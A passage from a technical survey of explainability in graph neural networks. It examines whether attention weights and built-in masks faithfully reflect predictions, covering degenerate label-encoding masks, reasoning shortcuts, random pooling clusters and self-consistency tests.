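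They attribute the difference to the way the two models compute attention. In GAT, the raw score is a part that depends on the receiving node plus a part that depends on the sender, followed by LeakyReLU. The receiver's part is the same for all its neighbours, and LeakyReLU doesn't change their order. So if one node outranks another at one receiver, it outranks it at every receiver they share. GATv2 applies LeakyReLU earlier, before the vector $a$ combines the numbers:

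$$e_{ij} = a^{T}\,\text{LeakyReLU}\big(W[h_i \,\|\, h_j]\big)$$

In GATv2, the ranking of neighbours by attention can differ from one receiving node to another. This makes it more expressive than GAT, but Shin and colleagues found that its weights were a less predictable guide to the output.

On the Infection dataset, the three-layer GATv2 classified 99.9% of test nodes correctly, compared with 92.7% for GAT, but its explanations were less plausible. GATT's AUC for finding the infection path in GATv2 was only 0.863, and averaging scored 0.472, about the same as guessing. The answer key may explain part of the gap between the two models, because a node at distance three must also have no infected node closer to it, and the evidence for that lies outside the path.

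SuperGAT, another attention model, is an exception like GATv2. Two versions of it gave correlations of 0.13 and 0.17 on Cora. Even for GAT, the high correlations can depend on a few edges. On Arxiv, the ordinary correlation was 0.78, but the rank correlation, which gives no extra weight to extreme values, was only 0.20.

### What the attention test leaves out

The test favors scores based on attention. Shin and colleagues set an edge's raw score to zero before the softmax rather than deleting the edge, since deletion could produce graphs unlike the training data. In our propanol example, changing C3's raw score at C2 from 2 to zero reduces its weight from 0.67 to 0.21. C1's raw score is already zero, so the test would record no effect for C1 whatever its message contained. An edge with a negative raw score would even gain weight. High-attention edges therefore tend to undergo a larger change,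 which helps to produce a correlation between attention and effect. Averaged attention has the same advantage and still does badly, so the advantage cannot explain the whole result.

Position in the tree may account for some of the rest. Suppose every weight in a two-layer tree were 0.25. An edge into the target would score 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.31, while an edge one step further away would score 0.06. GATT would favour nearby edges even if the network had learned nothing about which neighbours matter. Shin and colleagues' comparisons between versions of GATT all use the learned weights. Repeating them with equal weights, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did for text, would separate the effect of attention from that of distance.

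A more basic limitation is that the test changes attention but never node features. In propanol, C2 and both its neighbours are carbon atoms. If the input records only the element, all three send identical messages in the first layer. The attention weights sum to one, so redistributing them at C2 in that layer would change neither its new vector nor the prediction. Replacing the carbons with nitrogens, however, might change the label. A test of attention can therefore show which messages the output is sensitive to but miss the features that determine their content.

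The result also depends on how an edge is removed. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, compared two operations. One deletes the edge and recalculates the weights of the remaining edges, and the other blocks the edge's message but leaves all the weights unchanged. They used each operation to rank edges, then tested both rankings under both operations. In nine of the 11 usable combinations of dataset and model where the operations could give different results, each ranking scored better under the operation that produced it. Only three of the 11 used GATv2, and none used the original GAT or GATT. Still, the finding is a reason to treat the 0.85 on Cora as a result about reducing attention, which may not carry over to deleting citations from the graph.

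### Attention on slightly altered graphs

Small changes to a graph can greatly change attention weights. In *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) added edges and neighbours to a small number of nodes. On Amazon-Photo, a network of products, GAT's F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.24, and its attention weights also shifted.

They also deleted edges in order of attention. On the original graph, removing high-attention edges reduced accuracy more than removing low-attention ones, which suggests that even raw weights carry some information about influence. On the altered graph, removing low-attention edges raised the accuracy of GAT and GATv2. Those edges had been harming the predictions, so their low weights did not mean they had little influence.

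Their remedy, FGAI, trains replacement attention weights to meet four requirements. The top-ranked neighbours should mostly match those of the original attention, and the predictions should stay close to the original ones. Both the ranking and the predictions should also change little when the weights are slightly disturbed. On Amazon-Photo, FGAI kept GAT's F1 score at 0.86 after the alteration, and attention shifted about a fifth as much as before.

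Hu and colleagues treat stability as part of faithfulness, but the two can conflict. When GAT's F1 score falls from 0.82 to 0.24, the network is clearly computing something different, so a faithful explanation should change too. FGAI also takes its ranking of neighbours from the original attention. If that ranking was misleading, FGAI makes a misleading explanation more stable. FGAI most clearly improves the predictions, which no longer collapse when someone adds a few edges.

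### Training for concentrated attention

Another approach is to change the training so that the weights become easier to interpret. Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, studied simulated teams of three to five robots. Each robot is a node, and a single GATv2 layer combines the messages the robots send each other. Kailas and colleagues added a penalty on the entropy of the attention weights to the usual training loss:

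$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda H(\alpha), \qquad H(\alpha) = -\sum_i \alpha_i \ln \alpha_i$$

Entropy is high when attention is spread evenly and low when it is concentrated. Three equal weights have an entropy of 1.10, while weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39. The penalty pushes each robot's policy to rely on a few teammates, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

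They compared attention with GNNExplainer and GraphMask on three tasks: reaching assigned positions, moving through a narrow passage and finding a landmark. Their main measure gives higher scores to explanations that are both sufficient and necessary for the robots' actions. GNNExplainer scored highest on this measure without the penalty, but raw attention scored highest on all three tasks with it. Raw attention also became the most faithful of the three methods on a second measure.

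The robots mostly performed about as well as before. For teams of five, success at reaching the assigned positions rose from 80% to 90%. For teams of three looking for a landmark, it fell from 92% to 87%, and the average time increased from 112 steps to 145.

This is a favourable setting for attention. With only one layer, there are no later weights to trace, and GATT's scores would equal the raw weights. When the layer assigns the weights, each robot's vector contains only that robot's own observations, much like the separately encoded words for which Jain and Wallace found higher correlations.

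Some of the improvement may also come from how Kailas and colleagues test whether an explanation is sufficient. They run the policy with the attention weights themselves as a soft mask. If three teammates matter equally and each has a weight of one third, the mask weakens all three messages, and the robot's action may change even though the explanation is right. Concentrated weights avoid this problem because the mask leaves the main message almost intact.

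*i-WiViG* (2025), which presents a GNN for images, found a similar pattern with a different faithfulness measure, based on insertion and deletion. Its training includes a sparsity penalty that spreads the edge weights apart. On the dataset SUN397, the weights had a standard deviation of 0.35, compared with 0.03 for GSAT, and the faithfulness score was 0.51, compared with 0.04. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

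## The case that a mask can encode the answer and hide the reasons

Pressure towards a small mask can make a self-explainable GNN's mask less faithful, although concentrating attention made the robots' weights more faithful. The extractor can predict the label itself and then select a single node as a code for it. Azzolin and colleagues call the result a degenerate explanation, meaning a mask that gives the classifier the label but highlights nodes unrelated to how the model inferred it.

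### Counting red and blue nodes

Their example is a synthetic dataset called RBGV. Each graph contains red and blue nodes joined at random, plus one green node and one violet node that have no edges. The label is 1 if blue nodes outnumber red ones, and 0 otherwise. Since every graph has exactly one green and one violet node, their presence does not help predict the label.

Now consider this extractor $e$ and classifier $g$:

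$$e(G) = \begin{cases} \text{green node} & \text{if } \#\text{red} \ge \#\text{blue} \\ \text{violet node} & \text{if } \#\text{blue} > \#\text{red} \end{cases} \qquad g(\text{green}) = 0, \quad g(\text{violet}) = 1$$

In a graph with five red nodes and three blue ones, the extractor selects the green node and the classifier correctly outputs 0. If we recolour two red nodes blue, the extractor selects the violet node and the classifier correctly outputs 1. The model is always correct, even though its mask never contains a red or blue node.

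The extractor did the counting, but the mask doesn't show what it counted. The green node is not a sufficient explanation, because recolouring two unselected nodes changed the prediction. Several standard faithfulness tests can fail to detect this.

Exchanging green and violet in both rules gives a second model with the same predictions and the opposite explanations:

| Red nodes | Blue nodes | Label | First model highlights | Second model highlights |
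|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0 | green | violet |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | violet | green |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | green | violet |

The data and the loss give no reason to prefer either version. With ten classes and ten such nodes, there would be 3,628,800 equally accurate codes. A user who read the first model's mask as an explanation might conclude that green nodes cause label 0, and a user of the second model would conclude the reverse.

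### Two routes for the label

What goes wrong here has a general definition, which Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, state for any method that explains a prediction by selecting part of the input. Information about the label can reach the explanation through the values of the selected inputs, or through the fact that the method selected them. Let $x_v$ be the values in a part $v$ of the input, and let $E_v = 1$ mean that the method selects $v$. The explanation is "encoding" if, for some selections that actually occur, the label $y$ still depends on $E_v$ once we know $x_v$. In those cases,

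$$P(y \mid x_v,\ E_v = 1) \neq P(y \mid x_v)$$

Suppose half the graphs in RBGV have label 1. The probability of label 1 stays at 0.5 when we learn that a graph contains a violet node but rises to 1 when we learn that the extractor selected that node, so all the information about the label comes from the selection.

Encoding can also be partial. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, describe patients with chest pain, for whom a blood test for heart injury determines which image best predicts the risk of death. If the test is abnormal, a heart scan is more informative, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be. An explanation that shows only the more informative image gives one real reason but hides the blood test that made the image relevant. A mask on a graph could likewise show some of the real reasons and hide the rest, which would be harder to notice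 than a green node.

### The theorem

In plain words, Azzolin and colleagues prove that if every graph contains a recognisable node for each class, several popular models can reach the lowest possible loss with masks that do no more than name the class. The theorem has three conditions:

- Labels are deterministic, so a function $\phi$ gives every graph $G$ exactly one correct label $\phi(G)$.
- The data has an anchor set $\{z_y\}$, which consists of one node $z_y$ for each class $y$, with all of these nodes present in every graph.
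- The extractor is hard. It gives every node a score of either 1 or a fixed lower value $r$, and at least one node gets a 1.

Under these conditions, the pair

$$e(G) = z_{\phi(G)}, \qquad g(z_y) = y$$

achieves the optimal true risk for GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN. True risk is the average loss over the entire distribution that the data comes from, not just over the training set, so more data of the same kind would not remove this solution.

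The green and violet nodes are an anchor set for RBGV. Azzolin and colleagues suggest that background pixels and punctuation marks could serve as anchor sets in other kinds of data. None of these has to correlate with the label, so this failure differs from the one that Spurious-Motif tests. In Spurious-Motif, a model relies on a misleading pattern in the data, and a mask that highlights the pattern accurately shows what the model uses. With an anchor set, the model may solve the task in the right way and still produce a misleading mask.

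### What the code costs under each loss

The proof treats each loss separately. GSAT and LRI share a loss, and GMT-lin differs from GSAT only in how many of its message-passing layers use the mask, so the same calculation applies to all three. The classification loss is zero because the classifier is always right. The penalty, applied here to nodes instead of edges, is zero for a node at $r$ and $-\ln r$ for a node at 1. A mask with a single node at 1 therefore has a total loss of $-\beta \ln r$, the lowest possible for a hard mask.

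On RBGV, Azzolin and colleagues set $r$ to 0.3 and $\beta$ to 0.1, so highlighting the green node carries a penalty of 0.12. The label depends on the eight red and blue nodes in our example, and highlighting all of them would carry a penalty of 0.96. Miao and colleagues' proof left room for a tie between the correct subgraph and an arbitrary code, but here the code has the lower penalty. Every hard mask that reaches the minimum highlights just one node, and no single node can show which colour is more common.

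One simplification in the proof is that the classifier compares the scores of the green and violet nodes directly, whereas GSAT's training drops parts of the graph at random. With strict 0-or-1 draws and a score of 0.3, the violet node would remain in about three passes out of ten, and in those passes the classifier could not distinguish the node the extractor had selected from the other. The extractor could avoid this by lowering the violet node's score to 0. That would raise the code's penalty by 0.04, to 0.16, which is still far below 0.96, so the noise does not rule out the code.

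SMGNN penalizes the average score and adds a second penalty for scores between 0 and 1. The graph has ten nodes, so selecting one gives an average of 0.1. At the strength of 0.4 that Azzolin and colleagues use on RBGV, the first penalty is 0.04 for selecting one node and 0.32 for selecting the eight red and blue nodes. The second penalty is zero in both cases.

CAL is the most instructive of the five because its loss includes a check on the complement. It has three terms:

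1. One classifier must predict the label from the masked graph.
2. A second classifier reads the complement and must be as uncertain as possible about the label.
3. A third must predict the label from the masked graph's vector added to the vector of another graph's complement.

The second term does not rule out the code, even though the complement in RBGV contains every red and blue node. The network that processes the complement can turn any input into a vector of zeros and give each label the same probability, which satisfies the second term perfectly. Adding zeros to the masked graph's vector changes nothing, so the third term reduces to the first, and all three terms are zero. The second classifier's uncertainty would be evidence about the complement only if its training had rewarded correct predictions.

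The classifier that the proof needs is easy to build. If the green node has a score of 1 and the violet node 0.3, a linear layer can subtract the green score from the violet score and multiply the difference by, say, 10. A sigmoid turns the result, −7, into a probability of about 0.001 for label 1.

The extractor has stricter requirements. The green node in RBGV has no edges, so an extractor that passed messages only between neighbours could not bring it information about the other nodes, and could not produce this particular code. Azzolin and colleagues use a GNN that adds a sum over all nodes to every round of message passing, which lets the green node's vector contain the counts. In a small connected molecule such as propanol, ordinary message passing would be enough.

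### From single nodes to subgraphs

Many datasets have no set of nodes that recurs in every graph, so Azzolin and colleagues extend the idea to groups of subgraphs, one group per class. Every graph of a class must contain at least one subgraph from that class's group, and no subgraph may belong to two groups. The extractor selects the smallest available subgraph from the correct group, and the classifier outputs that group's label.

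A second theorem compares this code with a mask that shows the correct explanation. If the correct explanation for each class is at least as large as the largest subgraph in that class's group, the code's true risk is no higher than that of the correct mask for all five models. With $r$ at 0.7, for example, GSAT's penalty is $1.78\beta$ for a correct explanation of five nodes and $1.07\beta$ for a triangle that serves as a code. CAL does not penalize size, so the two masks tie. Because the proof uses only the size of the correct explanation, the same result holds for any other mask of that size, including one that highlights a spurious correlation.

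The size condition also limits the result. If a single chlorine atom determines the label, no code can be smaller than that atom, so the theorem gives at most a tie.

In one of Azzolin and colleagues' examples, the task is again to compare red and blue nodes, and every graph also contains a clique, six nodes all joined to one another. Graphs with label 1 also contain a star or a triangle, and graphs with label 0 may or may not. An extractor can then use the clique as the code for 0 and the star or triangle as the code for 1. Azzolin and colleagues say that these shapes carry no information about the label, which is slightly too strong, because a graph with neither a star nor a triangle must have label 0. When a graph does contain one of them, its presence doesn't determine the label, but the extractor can still encode the label by selecting either that shape or the clique.

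### Earlier cases in text and images

Researchers working on text met this problem first, in models where one network selects words from a document and another predicts the label from those words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) called the failure "degeneration" and gave a minimal example in which the first network selects the first word of the text for one label and the last word for the other. The network could also select a full stop in positive reviews and a comma in negative ones. Trained models came close to this. For a review of a beer that "looks pretty gross, actually, like swamp water", one model selected a full stop, the word "looks" and the word "no" twice.

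The paper's remedy is a third network that tries to predict the label from the words left out, while the selecting network learns to make it fail. CAL's second classifier also reads what the mask leaves out, but unlike that classifier, the third network is trained to predict correctly. On RBGV, it could count the red and blue nodes outside the mask, so training would penalize a mask with only the green node. Azzolin and colleagues object that this pushes the extractor to include everything that correlates with the label, whether or not the model needs it.

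Jethani and colleagues proved the closest earlier theorem, for images and tables. It covers methods that train a selector and a predictor together and penalise the number of selected features. If the label is deterministic and there are no more classes than features, the optimum selects at most one feature per input. They also showed that L2X, a method of this type, classified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from one selected pixel.

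The graph version of the theorem needs an anchor set because the nodes of a graph have no fixed order, so the classifier has to recognise a node by its features or connections. In an image, a pixel's fixed position alone can carry the code.

Jethani and colleagues propose training the predictor on random selections of the input, so that it cannot learn a code in which the selection itself signals the label. Azzolin and colleagues point out that this can fail on graphs, because removing nodes can change the correct label. For example, removing three red nodes from a graph with five red and three blue leaves two red and three blue. The correct label is now 1, but the training data would still use the original graph's label, 0.

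### Concepts with the wrong meaning

A related failure occurs in neuro-symbolic models, which identify concepts in an input and then apply fixed rules to them. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes a car that must stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is on the road. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights will always stop correctly. If engineers reuse its concepts in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will ignore pedestrians too.

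They call such solutions reasoning shortcuts and count them with a formula that covers every way of reassigning the concepts that still gives each example the right label. With only two concepts, "red light" and "pedestrian", the case where neither is present must stay as it is, but each of the other three combinations can become any of those three. That gives 27 solutions, 26 of which are shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. In its example, a model can swap two digits and still satisfy every addition constraint, much as our two models can swap green and violet.

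The car bases its decision on its concepts, even though they do not mean what people take them to mean. A degenerate mask, by contrast, misrepresents the model's own computation. Azzolin and colleagues consider supervising the concepts the only fully reliable remedy for reasoning shortcuts, but this is generally not possible for GNN masks because these models have no predefined list of concepts to learn.

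### Does training find these solutions?

The main objection to the theorem is that it proves misleading solutions exist, but not that training reaches them. The objection has some force because the classifier has not learned any code at the start of training, so selecting the green node does not help it. The extractor and the classifier would have to develop the code together, whereas a mask on informative nodes can reduce the loss from the beginning. Sharing one GNN between the two, as GSAT does, may also make a code less likely, but does not rule it out.

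The one-pixel digits show that training can find such a code in images, but L2X was strictly limited in how much it could select, and GSAT has no such limit. Azzolin and colleagues accept that training may produce a good explanation, but reply that practitioners can't control whether it does. They also report ordinary training runs on graphs that ended in degenerate masks.

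## Whether a correct prediction requires a correct mask

Azzolin and colleagues use degenerate explanations to show that, in theory, a classifier can be accurate even when the extractor keeps the wrong part of a graph. Controlled experiments in 2019 had already cast doubt on using accuracy to judge a mask. Defenders of built-in masks take high accuracy as a sign that the mask found the right part, since a classifier given the wrong part should make mistakes. Tai and colleagues, for instance, count accuracy among their four measures of explanation quality for this reason.

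### Colours, triangles and digits

Knyazev and colleagues used three tasks in which they knew in advance which nodes matter. In the first, every node of a random graph is red, green or blue, and the network has to count the green ones. The correct mask gives all green nodes the same weight and the others none. In the second, the network counts triangles, and a node's correct weight is proportional to the number of triangles it belongs to. The third task is MNIST-75sp, where the correct mask is the image patches on the digit.

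They tested each network on graphs like those in the training data and on harder ones, which were several times larger for the counting tasks and had added noise for the digits. Some networks learned their masks from the labels alone, while others also received the correct masks during training. The table shows results for top-k pooling, using GIN for the counting tasks and ChebyNet, a GNN that also averages features over more distant neighbours, for the digits.

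| Task | Mask learned from | Accuracy, ordinary graphs (%) | Accuracy, harder graphs (%) | Mask AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | labels | 99.6 | 17 | 75 |
| Colours | labels and correct masks | 87 | 39 | 99.9 |
| Triangles | labels | 47 | 18 | 63 |
| Triangles | labels and correct masks | 49 | 20 | 88 |
| Digits | labels | 92.9 | 68 | 52 |
| Digits | labels and correct masks | 95.1 | 90.6 | 100 |

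The first row is the clearest example of accurate predictions with a poor mask. The network counted the green nodes almost perfectly in ordinary graphs, although its mask ranked many other nodes above them. On larger graphs its accuracy fell to 17%, compared with 71% for a GIN with no mask.

A network can count correctly with a poor mask. Suppose, as an invented example, that the task is to count the green nodes in a graph with four green, three red and three blue nodes, and that a pooling layer ranks red above green and green above blue. If the layer keeps 70% of the nodes, it keeps all the red and green ones, and later layers can ignore the red ones and count four green ones. The count is correct, but the mask has an AUC of 50%, because green nodes rank above blue ones but below red ones. In a graph with 40 red, 40 green and 20 blue nodes, the same layer keeps all 40 red nodes but only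 30 green ones, so later layers can no longer count all the green nodes.

On the digits, a perfect mask improved accuracy on clean images by only about two points over a mask that was, on average, no better than random. The second mask's AUC had a standard deviation of 37 points across training runs, so some runs ranked the digit well above the background and others well below it, yet accuracy on clean images had a standard deviation of only 4 points. On noisy images, the networks with correct masks were 23 points more accurate.

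A correct mask does not guarantee a correct prediction either. In the second row of the table, the ranking is nearly perfect but accuracy on ordinary graphs is only 87%, probably because top-k pooling keeps the same fraction of nodes in every graph, while the share of green nodes varies. When Knyazev and colleagues instead kept every node whose weight exceeded a threshold, a GIN trained with the correct masks reached 100% on ordinary graphs and 96% on larger ones.

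They also looked for the important nodes in networks that had no mask. They removed one node at a time and measured how much the output changed:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{|y_i - y|}{\sum_{j} |y_j - y|}$$

Here $y$ is the prediction for the whole graph and $y_i$ is the prediction without node $i$. If a network counts four green nodes correctly, removing any of them lowers the count by one, so each gets a score of 0.25 and the other nodes get zero. For the GIN without a mask, these scores distinguished the green nodes from the others with an AUC of 99.2%. An ordinary network therefore contained information about which nodes mattered that top-k pooling trained on the labels alone had not captured. Deletion worked less well on the other tasks, with an AUC of 77% for triangles and 71% for digits.

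### What the reference masks leave open

All these AUC figures measure plausibility. A network could count the green nodes by counting all the nodes and subtracting the red and blue ones. A mask on the red and blue nodes would then be faithful, but it would score badly. The digits allow a similar strategy, because the nodes' features include their positions, and the empty patches show where the digit isn't. The pooling layer for the digits also comes after message passing, so a background patch's vector may contain information about the digit next to it.

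A second problem is that the figures of 99.6% and 75% do not describe the same graphs. Knyazev and colleagues computed each AUC over all of a task's test graphs together, but reported accuracy separately for each test set. The colour tests included a third set, with mixtures of red, blue and transparency absent from training. Suppose a pooling layer learned weights of 0.6 for red, 1 for green and 0.6 for blue. It would rank green first in every graph without the new colours, but would score a mixture of full red and full blue at 1.2, above green. The new colours would lower its AUC even if its mask was perfect on the graphs it counted correctly.

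### Why bad masks did not recover

Other evidence also suggests that wrong masks and correct counts occurred together. On the colour task, training starts from random values of the vector $p$, which scores the nodes. With three colours, green is equally likely to start in first, second or third place, so it starts first in only about a third of runs. Knyazev and colleagues trained networks on this task 100 times, some for longer than usual to see whether they would correct a bad start, and "never observed recovery". If that holds for top-k pooling generally, most of the runs behind the 99.6% must have ended with a wrong ranking.

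They compare the problem to the chicken and the egg. The network needs good features to decide which nodes to attend to, but it also needs good attention to learn those features. The mask multiplies each node's features, $Z = \alpha \odot X$, so it also multiplies the training signal that reaches the parameters $w$ that produce them:

$$\frac{\partial Z}{\partial w} = \alpha\, \frac{\partial X}{\partial w}$$

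If a red node starts with a weight of 0.60 and a green one with 0.05, the network multiplies the red node's signal by a number twelve times as large. It then learns to use the red node as well as it can, which reduces the benefit of changing the mask. Networks that also received the correct masks during training did not get stuck, and a bad initial mask only slowed their training.

The problem grows with the number of features. With sixteen colours, green would start out ranked highest in only one run in sixteen. In experiments with more features, mask AUC was mostly between 60% and 80%, and Knyazev and colleagues found that attention in this range had little effect on accuracy or reduced it.

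One of their results supports the defenders. Accuracy over all the colour tests together, including larger graphs and new colours, came close to 100% only when the mask was nearly perfect. It dropped noticeably even when the mask's AUC was 99%. High accuracy was therefore good evidence of a correct mask on this task only if it held on unfamiliar graphs.

They tried to exploit this by training masks to imitate the deletion scores of a network without attention, which requires no reference masks. On the digits, the masks had an AUC of 96.5% and the network classified 89% of noisy images correctly. On D&D, a protein dataset, they trained on graphs of up to 200 nodes and tested on larger ones. Accuracy was 30% without attention, 52% with attention learned from the labels and 54% with the imitated scores. D&D has no reference masks, so these results cannot show whether the gain from 52% to 54%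 came from better explanations.

### Random clusters that cost no accuracy

Research on pooling that groups nodes has found an even weaker link between accuracy and what the pooling layer selects. In *Rethinking pooling in graph neural networks*, Mesquita, Souza and Kaski (2020) took three pooling methods and spoiled how each forms clusters. Graclus groups connected nodes, so they ran it on the complement graph, which joins exactly the pairs of nodes that have no edge in the original. For DiffPool and GMN, they replaced the learned assignments with random numbers drawn before training and kept fixed. They trained every version 20 times.

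| Dataset | Graclus: original / complement (%) | DiffPool: learned / random (%) | GMN: learned / random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 (molecules) | 80.1 / 80.2 | 76.9 / 76.8 | 80.2 / 80.2 |
| IMDB-B (film actors) | 69.9 / 70.9 | 68.5 / 68.7 | 69.9 / 66.8 |
| Digits | 94.3 / 94.5 | 89.6 / 89.4 | 92.4 / 94.0 |

Corrupting the clusters made almost no difference to the scores, except that GMN dropped three points on IMDB-B. A network that averaged all the node vectors after three rounds of message passing did about as well as the networks with clusters, scoring 79.7%, 71.1% and 95.2%.

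Mesquita and colleagues trace this to the message passing before the pooling layer, which makes the vectors within a graph very similar. If every node's vector $z_i$ is close to the same vector $\bar z$, the vector of cluster $j$ is

$$x'_j = \sum_i S_{ij}\, z_i \approx \Big(\sum_i S_{ij}\Big)\, \bar z$$

Each cluster's vector is a multiple of $\bar z$ for any assignments $S$. With only one round of message passing before pooling, the vectors had less chance to become alike, and the choice of clusters mattered more. On the digits, Graclus fell to 89.1% and the complement version to 81.0%.

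Learned clusters may also be easy to replace because the networks barely learned to cluster the nodes. *Higher-order Clustering and Pooling for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) found that existing methods put most nodes into a few clusters when trained on graph classification. Bianchi and Lachi argue that the choice of task also matters. Random clusters preserve information about the nodes but scramble the structure of the smaller graph, which does little harm to performance when the label depends on a small motif that message passing has already detected. Bianchi and Lachi found that disrupting the pooling step reduced performance significantly on tasks that depend on the layers after pooling.

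von Pichowski, Scholtes and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Node Features in Graph Pooling*, partly confirm the 2020 result and explain where it should stop. They agree that networks without pooling are a strong baseline, but they attribute this to the data more than to the pooling methods. A pooling layer assigns nodes to clusters according to their vectors, so it must put two nodes with identical vectors in the same cluster. Suppose the best division of propanol separates C1 and C2 from C3 and the oxygen. If the input records only the element, a layer that reads the input directly can't make this division, because C2 and C3 are both carbon. Message passing can separate C2 from C3, since only C3 is next to the oxygen, but von Pichowski and colleagues show that in other graphs no number of rounds is enough.

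In six datasets, they found that clusters based on node features generally match poorly with clusters based on connections. Pooling did help on datasets that suit it, and adding information about each node's position improved it further. Random and learned clusters therefore score equally on many popular benchmarks, but not in general.

The result also applies only partly to masks. The entries of $S$ are not importance scores, and Mesquita and colleagues did not test top-k pooling. In Abate and colleagues' benchmark, the trainable methods that assign every node to clusters had similar accuracy on molecules and social networks, while the results of methods that keep only some nodes varied more. Discarding a node can lose information that merging would preserve. But the argument about similar vectors applies to top-k pooling. If message passing has made all the vectors in a molecule nearly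 alike, the classifier gets nearly the same input whether pooling keeps the oxygen or C1, so its accuracy can't show which choice was right.

### Different masks from the same data

Retraining tests self-explainable models more directly. If accuracy required one particular mask, two equally accurate copies of a model should have similar masks. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same data with different random seeds, which set a network's starting values and other random choices. The copies gave inconsistent explanations. Tai and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, meaning that the masks include edges the task does not need.

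Most of the results in the later paper on self-inconsistency by Tai and colleagues come from the same networks as that study, with ten copies of each model. On Benzene, GSAT's accuracy was 91.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points between copies. The average score it gave an edge was 57%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. One copy could therefore let through about half of the total edge weight and another about two thirds, without a clear difference in accuracy. The ranking of the edges was much more stable, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points in AUC.

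On Benzene, the model whose attention mask was trained with the classification loss alone matched GSAT's accuracy of 91.6%, although its mask's AUC was seven points lower. Comparing the two models by accuracy would therefore give no reason to prefer the one with the more plausible mask.

A model can also produce accurate masks but predict poorly, as happened with SMGNN on BA-2Motifs. Its accuracy averaged 95.5%, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Those figures would fit nine copies of the model scoring close to 100% and one scoring near 58%, which is little better than guessing between the two shapes. The masks had an average AUC of 99.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so even the copy that failed must have ranked the edges almost perfectly.

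Redundant edges remain after training because removing them brings little benefit. The same penalty strength applies to every graph in a dataset, so a penalty weak enough to preserve a ten-atom group also allows many extra edges in a molecule where a single bond matters. Researchers usually choose the penalty by accuracy on validation data, which also favours weak penalties because an extra edge rarely causes a mistake. Tai and colleagues found redundancy difficult to eliminate, so they combined the masks from several copies of the model and treated edges as unreliable where the masks differed. With five copies, this takes about five times as much computation.

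Disagreement between copies does not prove that any of their masks is unfaithful. Two copies may use different edges, in which case faithful masks should differ. The copies may also share the important edges and differ only in the redundant ones, as the stable AUC for GSAT suggests.

### Masks that change on a second reading

A single trained model can disagree with itself too, as the unstable edges on BA-2Motifs showed. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, call a model self-consistent if it produces the same mask again when it reads its own masked graph:

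$$e(G) = e(e(G))$$

They argue that a faithful mask should pass this test, but different masks can support the same prediction. A network that predicts "soluble" whenever a molecule has at least one –OH group might highlight both groups of ethylene glycol the first time and only one the second time, without changing the prediction. Passing the test also doesn't show that a mask is faithful. An extractor that gave every oxygen a high score and all other atoms a low one could be perfectly self-consistent, even if the classifier used the weakened signals from the other atoms.

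Tai and colleagues also trained the extractor and classifier further, penalizing differences between the first and second masks. In one example with five separately trained copies of SMGNN, this made the copies' masks more alike and closer to the human annotations. Much of the disagreement between copies may therefore come from edges whose scores are also unstable within a single copy.

In the later study, Tai and colleagues attribute the changes to edges whose scores depend on their surroundings, because the mask alters those surroundings before the second pass. Suppose the bond between C1 and C2 in propanol scores 0.60 at first, mainly because C2's vector contains information about the oxygen. If the mask weakens the bond between C2 and C3, less of that information reaches C2, and the score might drop to 0.40. A score that depends on the edge's own endpoints would change much less.

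Their correction for unstable edges lowers the original score $m$ according to the change $\Delta s$, with a constant $\eta$ that sets its strength:

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\, \Delta s)\, m\big)$$

With $\eta = 1$, the unstable bond's score falls from 0.60 to 0.60 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.48. A stable bond that scored 0.55 and changed by 0.02 falls only to 0.54, so it now ranks above the unstable bond. On Benzene, this correction made the attention mask more plausible, raising its AUC from 83.5% to 87.4%, while accuracy barely changed, from 91.6% to 91.4%.

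SMGNN's accuracy on BA-2Motifs stayed between about 95% and 97% when the size penalty was weak, and the important edges were mostly stable. As the penalty grew, those edges became unstable too, and accuracy fell to about 93% at a penalty of 0.5 and 81% at a penalty of 1. In this experiment, a drop in accuracy indicated that the mask had begun to lose edges the classifier needed, but accuracy did not show whether the mask contained unnecessary edges.

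### An experiment that could decide the matter

A decisive experiment would need a task with only one possible cause for each label. Ethylene glycol has two –OH groups, so two accurate networks could highlight different ones and both be right. A difference between their masks would not show that either was wrong. Colour counting comes closer if the test graphs contain new colours. A network that subtracts red and blue nodes from the total would then count every node of a new colour as green, and these errors would reveal its method.

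Researchers could train GSAT, SMGNN and a top-k network several hundred times each on such a task. They would need to record accuracy and mask AUC for each run, separately for ordinary graphs, larger graphs and graphs with new colours, because averages could hide accurate runs with poor masks. If every run that counted correctly on the unfamiliar graphs also ranked the green nodes first, high accuracy on those graphs would be strong evidence that a mask is correct on that task. Even a few accurate runs that ranked the green nodes low would show that a single model's accuracy does not guarantee that its mask is correct.

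## Whether information from outside the mask still reaches the prediction

The main argument for built-in masks holds only if the classifier receives no information from the parts of the graph that the mask drops. Most self-explainable GNNs do not fully meet this condition.

We can test this on propanol. We give the oxygen the feature 1 and each carbon the feature 0, and suppose the mask keeps the bonds C1–C2 and C2–C3 but drops C3–O. Read as an explanation, this mask attributes the prediction to the carbon chain. We then replace the oxygen with a fourth carbon, which turns propanol into butane, and keep the mask fixed. If no information from outside the mask reaches the prediction, the classifier must give both molecules exactly the same output.

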